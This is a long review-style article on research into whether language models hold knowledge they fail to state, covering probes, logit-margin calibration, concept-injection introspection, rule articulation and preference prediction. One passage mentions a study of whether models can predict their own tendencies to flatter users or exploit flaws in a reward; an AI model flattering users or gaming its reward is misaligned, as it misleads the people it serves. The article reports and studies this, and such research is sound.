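| Source of the verdict (Qwen3-0.6B) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 50% |
| Logit margin with the corrected cut-off | 81% |
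| The model's answer after four worked examples | 81% |
| Probe | 90% |
| The model's answer after extended reasoning | 90% |

The worked examples also helped mostly by moving the cut-off. They brought the average margin almost exactly to zero and left the answers in largely the same order. Extended reasoning did better than any cut-off could, perhaps because it let the model do more computation.

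The right cut-off depends on how the question is worded. A cut-off fitted to one wording gave only 63% to 75% accuracy on wordings that shifted the margins by about two standard deviations. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero. Anyone using a corrected cut-off would need to recheck it after changing the prompt.

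This bias doesn't seem to come from training models to please people, because Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES to nearly everything before its instruction training. Larger models mostly lacked the bias. Qwen3-4B was right 93% of the time without correction, and its margin was almost as informative as a probe. Qwen3-8B scored lower, at 85%, because 113 of its replies contained neither YES nor NO.

Correcting the cut-off improves verdicts without producing any reasons, so it could widen the discriminator–critique gap in a study that compares yes/no verdicts with critiques. It would not affect the 2022 measurement if the bias were the same for both answers in a pair, because Saunders and colleagues picked the answer with the lower flaw score.

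### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the margin together to diagnose a model whose answers are no better than guessing.

| Case | AUC of the logit margin | AUC of the probe | What would improve the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different cut-off |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Access to the model's activations |
| Absent | Near 0.5 | Near 0.5 | Neither of these |

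Qwen3-0.6B's verdicts on logic were mainly miscalibrated. To test whether the method could also return a negative result, the researchers gave the model a navigation task. An ant starts at a point on a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to say whether a proposed final position is correct. Each wrong position was the right answer to another problem, so wrong positions looked no different from right ones.

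The model answered YES to everything here too. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58, so Villuri and colleagues class the verdict as absent. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which is weak evidence of a concealed verdict but the closest their experiments came to one. "Absent" means only that a linear probe couldn't detect the verdict, and a more complex classifier might.

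Some failures fit none of the three cases. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, Qwen3-4B's margin had an AUC of 0.03 in one arrangement. The margin contained nearly all the information needed, but its ranking was backwards. Reversing the ranking would fix this, but no choice of cut-off could.

### When the visible text predicts just as well

In the logic task, answers could differ visibly only in the word YES or NO, and Qwen3-0.6B always gave the same one. Most earlier claims about hidden knowledge come from models that write their own answers, where a probe can pick up many other differences. Villuri and colleagues tested this by having models write the conclusions themselves. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted whether a conclusion was correct at least as well as a probe did. For Qwen3-4B, these features had an AUC of 0.95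 to 0.97, compared with 0.82 to 0.84 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions that were visibly wrong.

Poor labels can also make a model appear to have hidden knowledge. If researchers count an answer as correct because it shares keywords with the right one, a probe can succeed by detecting the keywords. Replacing such labels with stricter judgments reduced the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5% and changed which predictors worked.

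This doesn't refute Gekhman and colleagues, who used questions with short factual answers and whose experiment Villuri and colleagues didn't rerun. But a probe's success counts as evidence of hidden knowledge only if the probe outperforms predictions from both the visible text and the model's own logit margin.

### Knowing that a problem is unsolvable and saying so

A model may make up an answer to a maths problem that has missing information. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) investigated whether the model fails to notice the flaw or notices it but doesn't mention it. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lacked essential information or contained a contradiction.

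For each of seven models, researchers trained a knowledge probe to predict whether a problem was solvable and a verbalization probe to predict whether the model's response treated it as solvable. AUC ranged from 0.66 to 0.87 for the knowledge probes and from 0.83 to 0.94 for the verbalization probes.

The verbalization score differed more than the knowledge score between responses that made up an answer to an unsolvable problem and responses that admitted the problem was unsolvable. Warning models that a problem might be unsolvable also changed the verbalization score more. In Gemma 4 31B, the warning reversed the verbalization probe's prediction alone in 35% of cases and the knowledge probe's alone in 7%. Xiros and colleagues conclude that made-up answers mainly reflect a change in what the model says rather than in what it knows.

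The method makes part of this result almost inevitable. The verbalization probe learned to predict a response's content from activations recorded while the model was writing it, so its scores should differ between responses with different content. The knowledge probe learned to identify which problems the researchers had altered, and it could succeed even if the model never detected anything wrong. The two probes also relied on partly overlapping patterns, with similarity ranging from 0.26 to 0.65 on a scale where unrelated patterns would score close to zero.

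It is unclear whether models use the knowledge signal. In a 2025 experiment by Sanyal and colleagues, shifting activations along a solvability direction didn't change the final answers. But Xiros and colleagues report that shifting activations along directions from their own probes could make models better at declining unsolvable problems.

In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) found a larger gap on the easier question of what a user's request would require. They labeled each request by whether it needed outside information, whether it needed calculation or other processing, and whether it would change something, as booking a flight does. Four open models got all three labels right for 54% to 69% of requests, while probes on the same models did so for 92.5% to 94.8%.

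Much of that gap probably exists because the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models were given only a description of the categories and four examples. A simple classifier that counted words and pairs of words, trained on the same requests, got 83% right without using a language model. The probes were about ten points more accurate than text classifiers, and around 20 points more accurate on requests with deliberately misleading wording. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that the probes and the models had different kinds of help, and that they didn't test whether models use the information found by the probes to choose tools.

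### Detecting an error without finding the step

Even if a probe correctly detects an error, someone still has to work out what is wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes could help by identifying the step where a long solution went wrong.

Researchers studied two Qwen3 models working on hard maths problems. To find the step at which an attempt became hopeless, they restarted it from many different points and counted how often it still reached the right answer. The failing step was the first one after which the success rate never rose above 10%. Some attempts had no such step because they were either hopeless from the beginning or still recoverable near the end.

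A probe separated correct attempts from incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 or 0.78 for a classifier that used features of the text, such as how often the model backtracked. The probe was worst at detecting the attempts with a failing step. At a cut-off of 0.5, the probe for the 8B model classified 81% of these as probably correct, compared with 47% of the wrong attempts that were still recoverable.

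On 2,289 failed attempts by the 4B model, none of ten probes trained to find the failing step beat a rule that ignores the content and always picks the step at a fixed fraction of the attempt's length. The rule works fairly well because the failing step typically comes about 70% to 75% of the way through. An average of five of the probes did beat the rule in one of two versions, so the activations may contain a little more information than any one probe extracted.

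Subhnil and colleagues suspect that noisy labels were the main obstacle, because they restarted the attempts only a few times at each point. Better probes may improve the results, but a probe that detects an error doesn't necessarily locate it, and identifying the faulty step would be only part of a critique.

### Injecting a concept and asking the model about it

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested at Anthropic whether a model can report what is happening inside it, which probes can't show. In the method, called concept injection, researchers record a model's activations on text about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its activations on unrelated text. They add the resulting pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation. In that conversation, they tell the model that they sometimes inject "thoughts" and ask whether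 it detects one and what it is about.

The experimenter knows the right answer, as in the psychology experiments where researchers controlled the influences on people. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. In one example, Lindsey injected a pattern taken from text in capital letters, and Claude Opus 4.1 reported something related to loudness or shouting.

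Naming the concept doesn't by itself show that a model has noticed anything, because adding the pattern for bread makes the model more likely to write "bread" either way. This effect is a weaker explanation for a model saying "yes, I detect something", since bread has no particular connection to the word "yes". Lindsey also warns that models may make up other details, such as how an injected thought feels.

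In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. Qwen3-235B reported up to 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but never named the concept correctly in more than 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also the most common wrong guess of the other model, Llama 3.1 405B. If these models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is, and compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

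Some of the reported detections may not be real, because injection also makes Qwen3-235B more willing to say yes to strange questions about itself. At one injection setting, it said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, although it said yes more often when asked about injected thoughts.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026) gives the most detailed account of how this works. In Gemma 3 27B, researchers found components, which they call gates, that push the model towards answering "No" by default. An injected concept activates many components in earlier layers, each of which responds weakly to certain disturbances. Together, these reduce the gates' activity, and the model can then report an injection.

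When the researchers reset the gates to their normal level during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. To test naming separately, they started the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. Resetting the gates then reduced correct naming only from 57.7% to 46.2%. Naming relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers. This is better evidence than a successful probe, because the researchers changed the components and measured the effect on the model's answers.

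The detection mechanism resembles the judge who adds up many weak cues, because hundreds of thousands of components contribute to it and removing the most important few makes little difference. The model's default "No" resembles a badly set threshold. Weakening the model's trained tendency to refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models that accept images as well as text, and found that the gap between detecting an injected concept and naming it differs greatly between models. Qwen3-VL-8B detected 61% of the injected concepts with no false alarms, but named only 3.3% of them. It named 8.7% when asked for the first word that came to mind. Gemma 3 27B detected 45% and named about 35%, but named only 3% when asked for the first word. A model can therefore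 be good at detecting an injection and very poor at naming the concept, but this gap isn't a general feature of language models.

Small changes to the prompt could stop Gemma from reporting what it had detected. When it had to report whether there was an injection before describing the image, it named none of the concepts. Changing its activations in a later layer brought the naming rate back up to 39%, so the information was already available. Showing Gemma an unrelated object also reduced correct reports from 35% to 3%.

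But detection and naming aren't always separate. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into an earlier part of a conversation and stopped the injection before asking about them. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, prompts that made detection easier also tended to make the concept easier to identify from a list. The correlation across 24 prompts was 0.68, but it was weak and not statistically significant in two larger models. Lederman and Mahowald object that the lingering effect of an injection could make a concept more likely without the model recognising it.

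The Qwen model also had a strong default of answering "no". With a basic prompt, it gave "yes" a probability of only 0.3% after an injection, even though its middle layers showed clear signs that it had detected one. Adding an explanation of how a model might notice injections raised this probability to 39.9%, but raised it by only 0.6 percentage points when there was no injection.

A flaw in an answer reaches the model as ordinary text rather than as an artificial disturbance like an injection. A wrong sign in an equation doesn't have to make the model's activations unusual, so the mechanism that detects injections may not be involved in spotting errors. Explaining a bug also means saying how several parts of a program interact, while naming "bread" takes one word.

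## Experiments asking models to state the rules they follow

Asking a model to state a rule it follows is more like asking it for a critique than concept injection is. Researchers teach the model a rule or preference through examples in the prompt or through training. They confirm that the model follows it on new cases, then ask the model to state the rule or preference.

In these experiments, the researchers know which rule the model is following, which is rarely true with people. Reber knew the grammar behind his letter strings, but his participants may have sorted them by familiar pairs of letters instead. With a model, researchers can run thousands of cases to distinguish one rule from a similar one. They can also ask for the rule in a new conversation, where the model can't look back at its earlier answers.

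### Rules about short strings of words

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) describes an early version of this experiment. Its test, ArticulateRules, has 29 kinds of simple rule. A model receives strings of five words or digits, each labelled True or False according to a rule such as "contains the word 'lizard'", and has to label a new string. Some strings are altered to expose a model that has learned a slightly different rule, for example by replacing "cat" with "gato". In other tasks, the model receives similar examples and has to choose the rule from two options or state it in its own words.

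Sherburn and colleagues first gave the models only examples in the prompt, and scored each model on the three rules it applied best.

| | New strings labelled correctly | Altered strings labelled correctly | Rule chosen correctly from two | Rule stated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |

GPT-3 followed these rules well but could rarely state them. It couldn't recognise them either, so putting them into words wasn't its only difficulty. However, this version of GPT-3 was trained only to continue text, not to answer questions, so it may have failed because of the question format.

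The researchers then trained GPT-3 until it correctly labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings for ten rules. When asked to state the rules, it failed all 200 times. They trained it further on correct explanations of nine rules and tested it on the tenth, repeating this for each rule. It still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly, and it was right more than 15% of the time on only one. If GPT-3 had only lacked practice at explaining, this training should have helped more, although 500 examples covering nine rules is not much practice. Similar training did help it choose between two options. It beat chance on nine of the ten rules, up from about half.

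Training a model to follow a rule can also make it worse at stating the rule. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026), training a model to avoid certain ingredients raised its compliance from 4% to 90% but lowered its score for listing the constraints from 0.48 to 0.16 out of five. The model's verbal reports were still more accurate than a probe of its activations, and the paper concludes that the model had trouble listing its constraints on request but had not generally lost access to them. GPT-3's zero may likewise reflect the question and the training as much as what the model had learned.

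### Newer models and harder rules

GPT-4 did much worse on more complicated rules. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) had it learn the meaning of an invented word, such as "wudsy", from labelled objects that varied in size, colour and shape. Some rules combined features, as in "blue or small", and others depended on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue object". GPT-4 stated a rule and then labelled the next set of objects.

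For the rules that only combined features, GPT-4 labelled 93% of objects correctly towards the end, but its final statement was equivalent to the true rule only 44% of the time. It never stated any of the other rules correctly. However, its labels matched its own stated rule about 96% of the time, which suggests a smaller gap between following a rule and stating it than the other figures do. For example, when the true rule was "blue or small", it stated "small triangle or rectangle", which fit 70% of the labels it had seen.

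The match between GPT-4's stated rules and its labels is informative because GPT-4 was often wrong. When the correct rule depended on the rest of the set, the rules GPT-4 stated fitted about 77% of earlier labels, and it labelled 69% of later objects correctly. If the errors in its stated rules and its labels had been unrelated, the two would have agreed on roughly 60% of objects. They agreed on 95.5% of objects in the sample that Loo and colleagues checked, so GPT-4 was mostly following a rule that it could state, though the rule was imperfect.

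However, GPT-4 had written the rule before labeling the objects, so the rule may have influenced the labels. When it only had to label objects, its accuracy was 99% on the simpler rules and 74% on the others, about five points higher in both cases than when it also had to state the rule. It may have been using information that its written rules left out, though Loo and colleagues ran each list of objects only once.

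*The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports more evidence of unstated knowledge on tasks where models inferred a pattern from examples. It sorts the correct answers models gave after written reasoning by whether explicit or implicit inference had worked. Implicit inference alone had worked for 7.5 times as many of these answers as explicit inference alone on one set of tasks, and for 3.6 times as many on another.

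Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't always find the rule that people would. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models 480 puzzles from ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows how some coloured grids change, and the solver has to state the rule and apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3 solved 76% of the puzzles when it received the grids as numbers, and people who saw pictures solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or relied on an unintended pattern, compared with about 7% for people. The human figure is less certain because the researchers couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids.

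In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colours, sorted them by their code numbers and returned the second. This happened to give the correct grid. The model's explanation described this method accurately enough for a reader to see that it would probably fail on a similar puzzle. Beger and colleagues found that more than 90% of the grids they examined matched the stated rule, whether or not the grid was correct.

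When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the models were better at stating rules than at following them. O3 stated the intended rule for 40% of puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 24% and 6%. The models often misread the size of the grid, which could make an answer wrong even when they had identified the rule.

Newer models solve many more of these puzzles. *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) reports 87% accuracy for Qwen3.5-27B on text versions, up from 26% for the older Qwen3-32B. These scores measure whether the grids are correct, so the improvement could come from either better rules or better shortcuts.

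### Reporting preferences learned in training

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini preferences that common sense couldn't predict. They invented 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, and assigned each random weights between −100 and 100 for five features, such as ceiling height. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character without revealing the weights.

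The researchers then fitted weights to the models' new choices for each character, as in human policy-capturing studies. The fitted weights correlated with the assigned ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature.

Next, Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested whether practice with all 100 characters helped the models report the preferences they already assumed 100 new characters had. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched the fitted ones.

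| Correlation between reported and fitted weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, compared with the trained model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, before practice at reporting | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before practice | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after practice | 0.71 | 0.70 |

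Unlike GPT-3 in the earlier experiment, these models improved substantially with practice, and the improvement extended to decisions outside their training. We would expect this if they had information they hadn't learned to report. But even a correlation of 0.74 accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the weights.

The result for existing preferences is harder to interpret. A model could do fairly well by reporting what most shoppers want, since its own choices probably follow the same assumptions. Practice may have taught it to use the scale better, for example by giving larger negative numbers to unwanted features. Comparing it with the original model can't rule this out, because the original model makes much the same assumptions.

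Plunkett and colleagues note that the correlations after practice are close to the best human result, the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the experiments differed. The human participants had just made their choices and could remember some of them, while the models reported their weights without seeing any choices. The models had learned from characters who always weighed and added every feature, but many people used a shortcut. The human figure also averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figures pool all the characters.

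The model experiment has one clear advantage over policy capturing: the researchers assigned the weights at random, so a model couldn't get them right by repeating a common belief about what matters in a condo. People in policy-capturing studies usually bring their own preferences, which often resemble everyone else's. In both kinds of study, though, the researchers supply a list of features, and a critic wouldn't have such a list.

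### Knowing which sentence is grammatical

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) looked for grammatical knowledge that models from six families couldn't express. They extended an earlier finding by Song and colleagues from English to 101 languages, using 121,305 pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and "Many details remains to be worked out".

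The direct test checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence. In the other test, the researchers show the model both sentences and ask which is correct. They define the "inarticulate gap" as accuracy on the direct test minus accuracy on the question. These are the results for the largest model from each family, averaged over all the languages:

| Model | Direct test | When asked | Gap in percentage points |
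|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8B) | 79.2% | 57.3% | 21.9 |
| TinyAya (3.35B) | 74.6% | 54.8% | 19.8 |
| Qwen 3 (30B) | 78.1% | 68.7% | 9.5 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 79.5% | 74.0% | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 (35B) | 82.4% | 80.5% | 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 76.1% | 82.3% | −6.2 |

The training that turned Gemma 4 into a chat assistant lowered its score on the direct test from 85.6% to 76.1%, and its score on the question from 84.4% to 82.3%. The gap became negative because the direct test score fell further, not because the model learned to express its knowledge better.

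Chen and Jumelet conclude that the gap occurs mainly in languages with a lot of text on the web. In the smallest Gemma 3 model, it was 22.8 points for the seven best-represented languages and only 3.5 points for the least-represented ones, where the model was close to guessing and so had little knowledge that it could fail to express. This pattern disappeared in the largest Gemma 3 model, where the gaps were 3.8 and 4.7 points. Models before chat training also had gaps, which tended to occur in the same languages (a correlation of 0.60). This suggests that chat training isn't the main cause.

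Despite its name, the inarticulate gap doesn't measure how well a model explains anything. The model only has to say which sentence is grammatical, which it can do without being able to say that a plural subject needs a plural verb. A strong tendency to answer "1" could also produce a gap, just as a tendency to answer "YES" hid what Qwen3-0.6B could distinguish in logic problems. Checking the scores behind the answers would show how much of the gap comes from this bias. The models ran with their reasoning modes off, and the study covered only agreement between subjects and verbs or participles.

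### When written reasoning lowers accuracy

Writing the reason first improved verdicts in Mahmud's hardware test. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for tasks where reasoning first makes answers worse, starting with six on which verbal thinking hurts people's performance. On three of the six, models also tended to do worse when they reasoned in writing before answering.

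In one experiment, models had to learn an artificial grammar. They saw 15 valid strings and judged whether a new string was valid. Invalid strings differed from valid ones by a single letter. GPT-4o was right 87.5% of the time when it answered immediately and 64.4% when it reasoned first. Six of the other seven models tested both ways also did worse when they reasoned first, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy barely changed. On a smaller set of problems, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, got 57.7%, compared with 94% for GPT-4o answering immediately.

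The second task was to find a person's face among five similar ones. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 64% to 51%. All five other models also did worse, though one of the declines could have been due to chance.

In the third task, models learned labels for ten vehicles over repeated rounds with feedback. One feature predicted the label 80% of the time, but only a vehicle's unique colour always identified it. GPT-4o took an average of 2.9 rounds to learn every label when it answered immediately, and 12.5 when it reasoned first. The correct labels were already in the conversation, so the model only had to look them up, but reasoning seems to have led it towards a general rule that had exceptions. Because the model failed to use explicit information, the result is weak evidence of tacit knowledge.

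The grammar result is closer to Polanyi's pianist, since GPT-4o did better when it didn't put its judgment into words. It may still have been using a simple cue, such as unfamiliar pairs of letters.

The parallel with people failed on the other three tasks:

- *Contradictions.* People get worse at spotting a contradiction after explaining how both statements could be true. GPT-4o improved from 53% to 94% on one set of problems. Most models had started near chance, so they had little accuracy to lose, and written reasoning usually helps with logic. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had started highest, fell from 73% to 68%.
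- *Tilting glasses.* People judge when water will reach the rim more accurately by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Reasoning made no reliable difference to the models, which Liu and colleagues attribute to their lack of the spatial and motor intuition that people use.
- *Choosing a flat.* People chose worse after deliberating about many features they had seen only briefly. The models could consult every feature while reasoning, and the two Claude models improved. Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give any answer after reasoning.

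Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting these tasks for models may have removed whatever makes thinking harmful. Even so, the human research was a useful guide to where written reasoning lowers models' accuracy. Across all six tasks, Liu and colleagues found more and larger drops than in 378 earlier comparisons of models with and without written reasoning.

Later reasoning models still have this problem. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models could infer hidden rules in games. On one unusual chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 55% to 65% of the time, while comparable reasoning models stayed below 25%. In *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025), GPT-4o was generally more accurate than the reasoning model o3-mini at learning artificial grammars. These comparisons involve different models, so reasoning may not explain the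 whole difference.

Turning reasoning on and off in the same model is a better test. *SyntaxBench* (2026) did this with tasks about the characters in a piece of text. Reasoning made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and barely changed Gemma 4 31B's performance on four tasks it already did well. *BrainBench* (2026) found that reasoning helped with questions about social intentions but could lead a model to abandon a correct first answer about everyday physics.

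*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models tended to make more mistakes on questions about what other people believe when they reasoned for longer. Hard questions might cause both the longer reasoning and the mistakes, but limiting the length of the reasoning also reduced the problem. Whether reasoning helps evidently depends on the task and the model, so it won't necessarily help elsewhere just because it helps in code review.

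### Access to the process or a good guess

A model can state the right rule without any access to how it applied that rule. In ArticulateRules, the prompt includes the labelled examples when the model has to state the rule, so anyone good at such puzzles could work it out from them. Sherburn and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish introspection from predicting a likely continuation of the text.

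Plunkett and colleagues ruled out some of these guesses by using random weights and keeping the choices out of the conversation. But they don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have made the models more likely to produce matching reports. The use of characters makes this especially plausible, because a model could learn that Macbeth likes high ceilings as a fact about Macbeth, then use it both to choose and to answer questions, so its report would be accurate even if it hadn't examined its own decision.

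Another control is to ask a different model. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers and found that each model predicted itself better than other models could. Plunkett and colleagues point out that a model could do this by working out its answer internally and then reporting it, which wouldn't reveal why it gave that answer. The result also depends on which other model is used for comparison. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites a study of grammatical judgments in which similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports.

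*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found little sign that models have privileged knowledge of their broader tendencies, such as flattering users or exploiting flaws in a reward. Frontier models described their own behaviour no more accurately than small models did. When frontier models were shown the test questions, their predictions matched smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. Their predictions were no worse when the question didn't mention the model itself. The models seem to have been predicting how AI assistants behave in general, much as Nisbett and Wilson's participants relied on common beliefs about people.

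This is compatible with Plunkett and colleagues' results, because their models had learned unusual preferences that no one could predict from a general idea of AI assistants. Self-knowledge is hardest to distinguish from an outsider's guess when a model behaves like most others.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* proposes looking for computation that a model's decision and its report share. An accurate report doesn't establish this, because a separate process could reach the same answer. Sherburn and colleagues had suggested a similar test for models that state their rules well. Such a test requires access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

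## How much of human preference written criteria capture

In the rule experiments, the researchers usually chose the rule themselves, so they knew that a sentence could express it. Nobody knows in advance whether words can express what makes readers upvote one story and ignore another. But researchers can test how well the best written criteria they can find predict people's choices, and whether a model that learned directly from those choices predicts them better.

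In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of human preference written criteria capture. They used CreativePreferences, a collection of 2.8 million texts and 317 million human judgments. The texts come from seven fields: code, mathematics, law, academia, journalism, fiction and humour. They set up 42 prediction tasks, such as predicting whether a project's maintainers merged a code change, or whether an article was among the BBC's most-read. Nobody made these judgments for the study. About 16 million are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest come from totals such as upvotes and likes.

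### Three predictors

The study compares three ways of predicting which texts people favoured:

- *Programs* compute properties of the text, and a trained model combines the results.
- *Programs plus written criteria* add scores from a language model, Gemma 4 31B, which reads each text and rates it on criteria such as whether a story has awkward rhythm when read aloud.
- *The full model* is Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model trained on the texts and the verdicts themselves. One version also receives the criterion scores, and the researchers use whichever version does better.

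The researchers call the programs verifiers, but only 17 of the 940 properties check something like whether code passes its tests. Nearly all the others are surface statistics. For example, the program meant to assess a story's plot measures the story's length, its paragraphs and how often words end in -ed or -ing. The first predictor is therefore a poor guide to what careful automatic checking could achieve.

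The articulability gap is the full model's AUC minus that of the programs plus written criteria. For upvotes on stories, the three predictors scored 0.609, 0.665 and 0.792, so the gap was 0.127. Since guessing gives 0.5, the share of predictable preference that the written criteria captured was

```
(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) ≈ 57%
```

The share of human preference that written criteria capture measures something different from the discriminator–critique gap, because the criteria have to work for every story in the task, while a critique concerns one text. A critic could point out a hole in a particular plot even if no general list of criteria predicted upvotes well. A high share also doesn't mean that a short explanation would be enough. The story predictor scored 0.607 with eight criteria and needed 144, with fitted weights, to reach 0.665.

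### Looking for missing criteria and misleading cues

The researchers would have overestimated the gap if they had overlooked good criteria. They started from 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. They then showed language models examples that the existing criteria got wrong and had the models propose more, stopping when new criteria no longer helped much.

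To estimate what they had still missed, they borrowed a method from ecology called capture–recapture. Ecologists mark the fish they catch, release them, and see how many fish in the next catch are already marked. If most are, few fish remain uncaught. Here the "fish" are proposed criteria. Suppose the last round of searching produces 20 proposals, of which 12 repeat earlier criteria and eight are new. The new share is 40%, so the criteria already found account for about 60% of what the search tends to propose. If they raised the AUC by 0.03, the estimate for the rest is

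```
missing value ≤ gain so far × new share / (1 − new share)
              = 0.03 × 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.02
```

The estimate assumes that the search finds the most valuable criteria first. The researchers tested this by cutting seven searches short at a total of 30 points and checking whether the later gains stayed within the estimate. The gains did so at 18 points according to the paper's appendix, although a footnote gives 30. From the third round on, the estimate held at 13 of 16 points.

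As a harder test, the researchers added criteria from three other published methods to see whether a different search would find more. The improvement exceeded the estimate on ten of 13 tasks, so the estimate covers at best what the same search would have found by continuing. With the extra criteria and the allowance for missing ones, the average uncaptured share on these tasks fell from 38% to 21%. Written criteria caught up with the full model on two of the 13 tasks, and the remaining gap was tiny on several others.

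The gap would also be too large if the full model relied on cues unrelated to quality, such as a notice added by a moderation bot. To find such cues, the researchers checked whether each criterion still predicted the verdict after they scrambled the text's words, and whether it worked among texts of similar length, date or topic. A language model then judged whether each criterion measured quality. To test this procedure, the researchers added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. It caught both criteria that depended on the mark, including one worded as a comment on comic technique.

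Spangher and colleagues removed some misleading cues from the texts and statistically subtracted the influence of others from the full model's score. After the subtraction, the full model beat the written criteria on only three of 13 tasks. On one of the other ten, acceptance at the machine-learning conference ICLR, its score fell from 0.777 to 0.654, slightly below the written criteria's 0.668. The researchers consider those ten results uninformative because the subtraction also removes real quality, since a longer story, for example, may also be a better one. That is fair, but the published shares use the scores from before the subtraction.

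Another problem with upvotes on stories is that the time and order of posting predicted them better (0.829) than the full model did. Among stories posted at a similar point in the order, the gap was about 30% smaller.

### Results by field

Written criteria captured at least 85% of predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, creative writing and peer review. Individual tasks varied more:

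| What the predictors had to identify | Programs | Plus written criteria | Full model | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers that won a bounty | 0.691 | 0.714 | 0.738 | 90% |
| Public comments that a US agency answered | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Programming answers that the asker accepted | 0.639 | 0.733 | 0.764 | 88% |
| Articles among the BBC's most-read | 0.672 | 0.778 | 0.823 | 86% |
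| Jokes with many upvotes | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Mathematics answers with many votes | 0.575 | 0.640 | 0.688 | 74% |
| Papers with many citations | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Stories with many upvotes | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |

The researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words, but written criteria captured about 85% of human preference there, which is much closer to the figure for code than to the one for fiction. Only creative writing and peer review differ clearly from the other fields, and the evidence for them comes from a handful of tasks. Only 28 of the 42 tasks had all the predictors needed to calculate a gap.

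The percentages also describe only what a small model could predict from the text. For ICLR papers, the average recommendation of half the reviewers predicted the final decision with an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.777 for the full model. Some of what reviewers respond to must therefore be missing from all three predictors. A stronger full model could capture more of it and widen the gap, though better criteria could narrow it.

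### Why crowds might leave more unsaid

The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgment, with a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks. Expert selections had the smallest gaps and crowd votes the largest. Spangher and colleagues see this as consistent with Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge, which people acquire by living in a community.

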